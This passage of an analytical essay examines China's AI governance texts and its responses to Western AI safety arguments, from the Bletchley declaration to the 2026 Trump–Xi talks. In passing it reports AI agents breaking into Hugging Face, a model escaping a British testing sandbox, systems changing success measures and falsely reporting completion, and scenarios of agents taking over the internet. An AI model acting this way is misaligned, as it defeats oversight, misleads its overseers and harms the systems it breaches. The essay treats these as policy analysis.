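| Governance initiative, 2023 | Equal rights to develop and use AI; more say for developing countries; talks on a UN institution | Test and manage systems by level of risk; keep AI under human control |
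| Governance action plan, 2025 | Digital infrastructure, open-source exchange, shared standards, training for developing countries | Assess risks, share information on threats, prepare for emergencies |
| Ethics action plan, 2026 | Ethics throughout AI's life cycle, agile governance, ethics education, a smaller digital divide | Prevent and control risks by category and tier |

The position paper contains a rare official acknowledgement of foreign sources. The ministry said it based its recommendations on China's own policies and practices "with reference to useful international experience". Emmie Hine, who had worked with Luciano Floridi on a comparison of American and Chinese policy documents, quotes this line in an essay from around the end of 2023, *China's Incoming AI Ethics Leadership Push*. The line confirms that the drafters consulted foreign sources, but the ministry did not name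 any foreign text, so it is unclear what they used.

The phrase about human control is older than any of the four texts. The science ministry's committee wrote in 2021 that AI must always remain under human control, and the diplomats repeated it. Xi also used the phrase at the 2026 World AI Conference, where he said that AI should "always remain under human control".

Alongside the 2025 plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the White House had released its own AI plan, titled "Winning the Race". By mid-September 2026, Singapore was considering an invitation to join a group that was very probably this organisation. The Straits Times called it a "China-led AI bloc", a label that is awkward for China because its government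 campaigns against blocs.

The industry ministry, which had issued the ethics-review measures that spring, helped guide the drafting of the 2026 ethics plan. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan fits within the UN's Global Digital Compact and calls for each country to act "in light of their national conditions". It encourages developers to share tools for explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias. Xinhua's summary does not mention loss of control or weapons, although the plan came out at the conference where Xi spoke about human control.

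Hine had given a 70% chance that within two years China would release a highly influential ethics framework for developing countries, tied to the Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital projects abroad. The 2026 plan only partly fits this forecast. It is about ethics and gives priority to developing countries, but it came about half a year later than she predicted, works through the UN and has yet to show much influence.

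### Development rights, access and blocs

Three demands in the Chinese texts have no counterpart in Western frontier safety frameworks or the safety chapter of the EU code. The first is that every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI. The second is that countries with the technology should help others get it. The third is that nobody should obstruct another country's progress by "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups", in the words of the 2023 initiative.

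Western safety texts begin with the problem of containing a dangerous model, while the Chinese texts begin with the problem of countries that lack a model. Western governments do discuss access elsewhere, for example in the OECD principles, which include inclusive growth.

Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants a system to read chest X-rays in district clinics. Anthropic's policy and the EU code might protect Zambians from a model that helps terrorists, but neither would get the ministry a model, computers to run it or staff to maintain it. The 2025 Chinese plan promises cooperation on all of these, at least on paper. But the plan has no tests or thresholds, so it would not help the ministry decide whether a downloaded model was safe.

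The demand for access also serves Chinese interests. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di Dongsheng argues that open models draw foreign developers and poorer countries into China's orbit, a tactic that recalls Mao's "encircling the cities from the countryside". In the state-run *Global Times* article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) count the free release of the Kimi K3 model among China's contributions to global governance. Xue Lan, chairman of the science ministry's committee, and Chen Ying make a gentler argument in the *People's Daily* article *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (2026).

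Some American analysts see China's AI diplomacy as a commercial threat. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that if Chinese standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American ones will face higher costs and political dilemmas. They add that China has so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". This description fits the binding content rules fairly well, but the latest version of TC260's framework much less so.

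Hine raises an ethical objection to China's position paper, which asks for full respect for each country's own principles and practices, as the science ministry's committee did in 2019. She thinks one could read this as a demand that others tolerate abuses of AI, including the surveillance of Uyghurs. A country can have good reasons to want different privacy rules, so her objection doesn't justify dismissing every call for pluralism. But the Chinese texts offer no way to tell a legitimate difference from an abuse.

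### The Bletchley signature

On 1 November 2023 China joined the United States, Britain, the EU and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The signatories recognised that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk.

That language comes from alignment research, and the Chinese government had probably never signed a document that used it before. The draft was British-led, so China's signature shows that it would accept the language, but not that its own officials would have written it. None of the four diplomatic texts contains anything as technical.

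Hine calls the declaration a "bare minimum form of cooperation" and explains it with the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin and thick values. Governments can easily agree on the thin idea that AI should not threaten humanity's existence, but they disagree once they have to give an idea like privacy a thick meaning by deciding who may read whose messages.

China's later choices fit this account fairly well. It took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign their statement, which went further on severe risks. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which contained little about catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement.

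### The call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report his prediction that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that slowing down would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and that Washington should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

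On Monday a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development together. Guo did not deny that AI might be dangerous. Zeng Yi had used the phrase "vicious competition" in 2021 when he criticised countries that try to isolate others, and Guo probably meant much the same. A Global Times editorial had already dismissed the essay as a "Cold War" tactic.

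China issued its own warnings within a day of that reply. On Sunday the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks of AI. Rao (2026) points out in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one of them was the risk to the country's political regime. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious threats to China's critical infrastructure. On Monday, the day Guo spoke, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, with its warning that AI was already improving itself.

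Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, but President Trump, like Beijing, rejected a slowdown. He played down the calls on Sunday, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Any explanation of Beijing's position based on something specific to China must therefore account for Trump's similar response.

### Refusing the plan and sharing some of the worry

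A government can believe that AI might escape control and still refuse a plan to slow AI development that would leave the country permanently behind. Suppose American models are eight months ahead and both countries agree to work at half speed. Chinese developers would then need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level. If the chip restrictions also stay in place, they might never catch up, so to Beijing the agreement would mean accepting second place.

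In Amodei's view, a slowdown is possible only if chip restrictions give the Americans time for it. Without them, China would close the gap while the Americans slowed down, and the Americans would have to speed up again. However, the same restrictions are the best evidence for Chinese readers who think the safety argument is a cover for containment. Amodei needed China's cooperation, but he asked for it in an essay that described China's success as a grave danger.

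A commentary by Zhong Yan on the website of *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the journal of the Party's Central Committee, had already shown how the two positions fit together. It was published on 24 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhong explained the incident with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth to make them. Zhong wrote that the AI has no malice and removes obstacles because they are in the way of its task.

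This standard argument from alignment research appeared, credited to its author, on the website of the Party's leading journal. Zhong also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong included the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines, but concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

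The commentary's remedies are quite different from Amodei's. Zhong wanted monitoring, early warning, guardrails on leading models, clear limits on what agents may decide, and open-source cooperation. In the last sentence, Zhong opposes stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. So two months before Amodei's essay, Chinese readers had a version of the alignment argument that included an objection to American export controls.

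Risk made up a similar share of Xi's speech that month. According to Zhong, only one of Xi's four proposals was about risk and control. The others were about openness and innovation, exchange between civilisations, and global governance.

### From the September summit to Shenzhen

The two governments kept talking while their officials traded accusations. They had held one formal round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had also held 14 rounds of unofficial discussions on AI and international security since October 2019.

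Less than two weeks after the fearmongering remark, the two presidents met again and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports, citing the White House, that they agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House now applies the term to all AI, so the change is not a sign that either leader had adopted the concerns of alignment researchers.

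Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to jointly address its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but mentions no settlement on AI chips or export controls.

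On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. The blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only concrete example, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

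That would go further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording covers every military decision that uses AI, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

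The guardrails are therefore an agreement in principle, as described by the American side. They are weak evidence that Beijing has accepted a Western safety argument, and they do not concern slowing AI development. They do show that China will discuss AI risk with Washington when Washington approaches it as an equal and does not require it to accept second place.

### The *Qiushi* article

*Qiushi* published its strongest warning on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The article warned that an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) might leave AI pursuing aims people never wanted, which could endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest statement on existential risk from any Chinese outlet of such authority. The article does not call for slowing AI development.

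The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, but the Chinese wording in *Qiushi* suggests that it was not copied directly. The usual Chinese translation of Good's term is 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 is the word for a bomb going off. *Qiushi* used 爆发, the word for an eruption or an outbreak, and some Chinese readers took the phrase as the looser "intelligence burst". The author may have wanted a milder term, or may not have had the standard translation in mind.

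Chinese readers did not need foreign sources to find the idea. In July an essay from the *Economic Observer*, a Beijing business newspaper, traced recursive self-improvement from Good to the American alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and on to Bostrom. It criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for proposing rules based on what a model can do, and suggested regulating the loop itself. The essay sorts AI research tools into five tiers:

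1. Ordinary help with research needs no special limits.
2. Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
3. Systems that propose their own hypotheses and change their own structure need limits on their resources and access, and outside tests.
4. Systems that do most of the research need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Nobody may develop full self-improvement without supervision, and experiments need joint international assessment.

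This is a more definite limit on AI that builds AI than anything in TC260's framework. In October the technology outlet DeepTech深科技 reported on a paper from a Cambridge programme, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its 22 authors, which warned that AI might soon make a year's progress in five weeks. The *Qiushi* article's idea of an intelligence explosion could have come from either, or from dozens of other Chinese reports. The idea almost certainly began in Western alignment research, but nobody has established how it reached the journal.

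How much the article reveals about policy is also uncertain. An article in *Qiushi* has to be acceptable to the Party, but it can be the journal's own view and need not announce a decision. Earlier texts from the journal and its sister publication that year took quite different lines:

- In May Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, described AI in *Qiushi* as a strategic contest that would help decide China's future.
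- In June Yang Jianlei wrote in *Red Flag Manuscript*, which the same publisher issues, that panic about machines replacing humans was one of the "fogs" obscuring the subject. AI was a tool of production with no will of its own.
- In July Zhong Yan explained the paperclip argument on the *Qiushi* website.
- In November came the warning about human survival.

Different people wrote these texts for different purposes, so they are not successive versions of one position. Still, the same journal probably would not have published the November article in May.

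### Why the Western argument met resistance

Distrust of American motives is the best explanation for the reply in September. The same complaint appears in Guo's answer, the Global Times editorial and Zhong's last sentence, and the chip restrictions give it a factual basis. Distrust also explains why China refused a slowdown that came with export controls but agreed within two weeks to a safety channel between equals. It cannot explain why the Party press discussed the danger at all, since *Qiushi* would have had no reason to repeat the argument if the Party saw it all as an American trick.

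Many Chinese commentators also trust their state to keep control of the technology. Yu Yongjie argued in *Beijing Youth Daily* on 21 September that technology companies in the United States pay for candidates and lobby for policies, so the public has good reason to fear how they will use a powerful invention. In China, Yu wrote, any force that damages society's basic welfare "will certainly" face correction. Yu thinks this is why people in the West are more anxious about AI than people in the East. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a practical version of this confidence, the belief that officials would shut the system down, cut off the internet and arrest whoever was responsible.

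Yu has a point about companies, since a government that can halt a firm's training run overnight has a tool against reckless developers that Washington mostly lacks. But the argument is about controlling people, while alignment researchers worry about controlling the model itself, which policing can't do. Shutting a model down in one country also doesn't stop copies running in others, and copies of China's best models are always running abroad because those models are open. Kimi K3, one of the most capable, got around a British testing sandbox that August.

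The leadership may not feel confident, either. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, treats China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control, and Chen Yixin listed the regime among the things at risk. A Party that worries AI might threaten its power has a strong motive to keep systems obedient. It is less clear that this motive would lead it to study deceptive models as well as disobedient chatbots.

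Journalists on both sides favor cultural explanations. The New York Times article contrasts Western visions of apocalypse with a Chinese view of AI as part of nature. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk argued that the science fiction Western developers read when young has shaped how they think about AI. Yu begins with the mad scientists of Western films. Culture may well affect which warnings sound natural to the public, but it is a poor explanation for a change within one year, and Zhong used both the paperclips and *The Terminator* in a Party commentary.

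The last possibility is that the Chinese debate is catching up. In January *People's Daily* ran a conversation with Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of human extinction had always existed. The Hugging Face break-in then gave Chinese writers a real event to discuss. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans had long interpreted every new development as a step toward artificial general intelligence, while China's leaders had weighed each piece of evidence without that conclusion in mind. If he is right, further incidents should persuade those leaders more than essays would.

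Chinese researchers are far from settling the debate. Ma Xingjun of Fudan University told the news site The Paper in September that talk of AI doom was exaggerated and that AI was still a tool. But he works on making AI self-improvement safe, and he had seen systems change the measure of success and then report that they had finished the job. He thought developers should build safety into a model's basic training from the start.

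Chinese companies meanwhile treat self-improvement as a goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. They can copy published methods, but American laboratories keep some of their safety work private, and a method that works on one model may fail on another.

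Distrust best explains why Beijing refused to slow down, and a changing domestic debate best explains why it has begun to share the worry. Confidence in the state probably makes the worry less urgent, and culture explains fairly little.

### The climate parallel

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industry and technology, thinks climate change offers a precedent. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), he writes that China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but spent years resisting binding limits on emissions. In 2007 Hu Jintao argued that rich countries should cut first, because developing countries had to put economic growth and people's livelihoods ahead of everything else. Some Chinese commentators went further and called the whole subject a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back.

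Chan dates the change to a national assessment that twelve Chinese government agencies published in 2006 after four years of work. It found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan, and talk of a conspiracy faded, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan concludes that Chinese officials will take AI safety seriously when they see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He adds that this doesn't require them to believe superintelligence is close.

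The situation in September 2026 is strikingly similar, including the suspicion that foreigners have invented a danger to slow China's growth. This history also fits Singer's observation that an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy once officials can trace it to Chinese roots. On this view, a Chinese equivalent of the 2006 report would influence Chinese policy more than any Western essay. For such a report, twelve agencies might study what a runaway agent could do to China's power grid, banks and hospitals. Chen Yixin's essay on critical infrastructure is a small step in that direction, although he was thinking of American models.

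The climate parallel is weakest on incentives. China could cut emissions while building a new industry, because it could make solar panels, batteries and electric cars, sell them abroad and import less oil. Safety testing is a much smaller business, and slowing AI development earns nothing. A stronger AI model might also give a country a military advantage, which burning more coal does not. China accepted that climate change was a real danger and invested heavily in clean energy, but even with the incentives in its favour, its emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2011.

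There may also be less time than there was with climate change. China needed four years for its climate assessment and another five to build clean technology into its national plan, whereas Amodei warned of agents that could take over the internet within a year.
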